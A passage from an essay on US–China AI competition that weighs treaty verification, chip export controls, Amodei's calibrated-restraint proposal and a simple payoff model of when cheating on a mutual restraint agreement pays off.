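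The argument is strong against a treaty that nobody can verify. In the earlier example, a state that complied while its rival cheated would give up its chance to race and get nothing in return. But the argument doesn't show that verification is impossible. Its main historical example, Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles, was a failure of enforcement. As the paper acknowledges, the other powers knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the will to respond.

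Their alternative also needs much of the same verification. A government that wants to keep advanced chips out of China has to know where the chips are and who is using them remotely. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American control of the key technologies could last five to ten years, but they accept that the controls leak badly today. They disclose that the part of their paper making this case was largely the work of Anthropic's Claude. If the United States could track chips well enough to enforce its export controls, it would also have solved part of the problem of verifying a treaty.

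They treat the danger from AI as coming almost entirely from China, and give little weight to the harm that a hastily built American AI could do. In the simplest race model, if the harm is large enough, caution is the better choice even when the rival races.

Kumari explains that Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but only by as much as their lead over China allows. If they were six months ahead and slowed to three-quarters of China's speed, they would lose the whole lead in two years. He would use export controls and better security against theft to widen the lead over the next three to five years, which would leave more time for safety work.

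This form of restraint doesn't depend on trusting China. But as the Cairo Review warned, efforts to hold China back could ruin the chances of a later agreement. The United States would then need to give China some assurance that it would relax its controls in return for verified restraint. Without that assurance, China would have less reason to accept inspections.

### Making restraint reciprocal

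Amodei argues that an agreement with China would need either strong verification or terms so limited that breaking them wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage. He lists possible agreements in order of ambition, starting with bans on particular dangerous uses and joint testing for severe risks, followed by a global standards body and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A broad limit on the pace of AI development would be the hardest to keep, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous.

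There is some precedent for starting with shared interests. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while continuing their own arms race. The United States and China could similarly agree to keep AI from helping terrorists make a pathogen, since neither would gain a military advantage by breaking that promise.

An agreement to limit development itself would have to rely on each side's threat to end the agreement if the other cheats. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 a month to each side for the next two years, or 72 in total. A side that cheats gets 7 a month until its rival finds out, after which the agreement ends and both get nothing. Cheating for ten months brings 70, which is less than restraint brings, but cheating for eleven brings 77, which is more. Restraint therefore holds if each side would discover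 a breach within ten months.

If a company or state could gain a decisive advantage within six months of breaking its promise, its rival would have to discover the breach early enough to respond before then. This period will shorten as AI research speeds up. Inspections twice a year might be enough while new models take many months to develop, but they would come too late if AI systems were doing most of the research.
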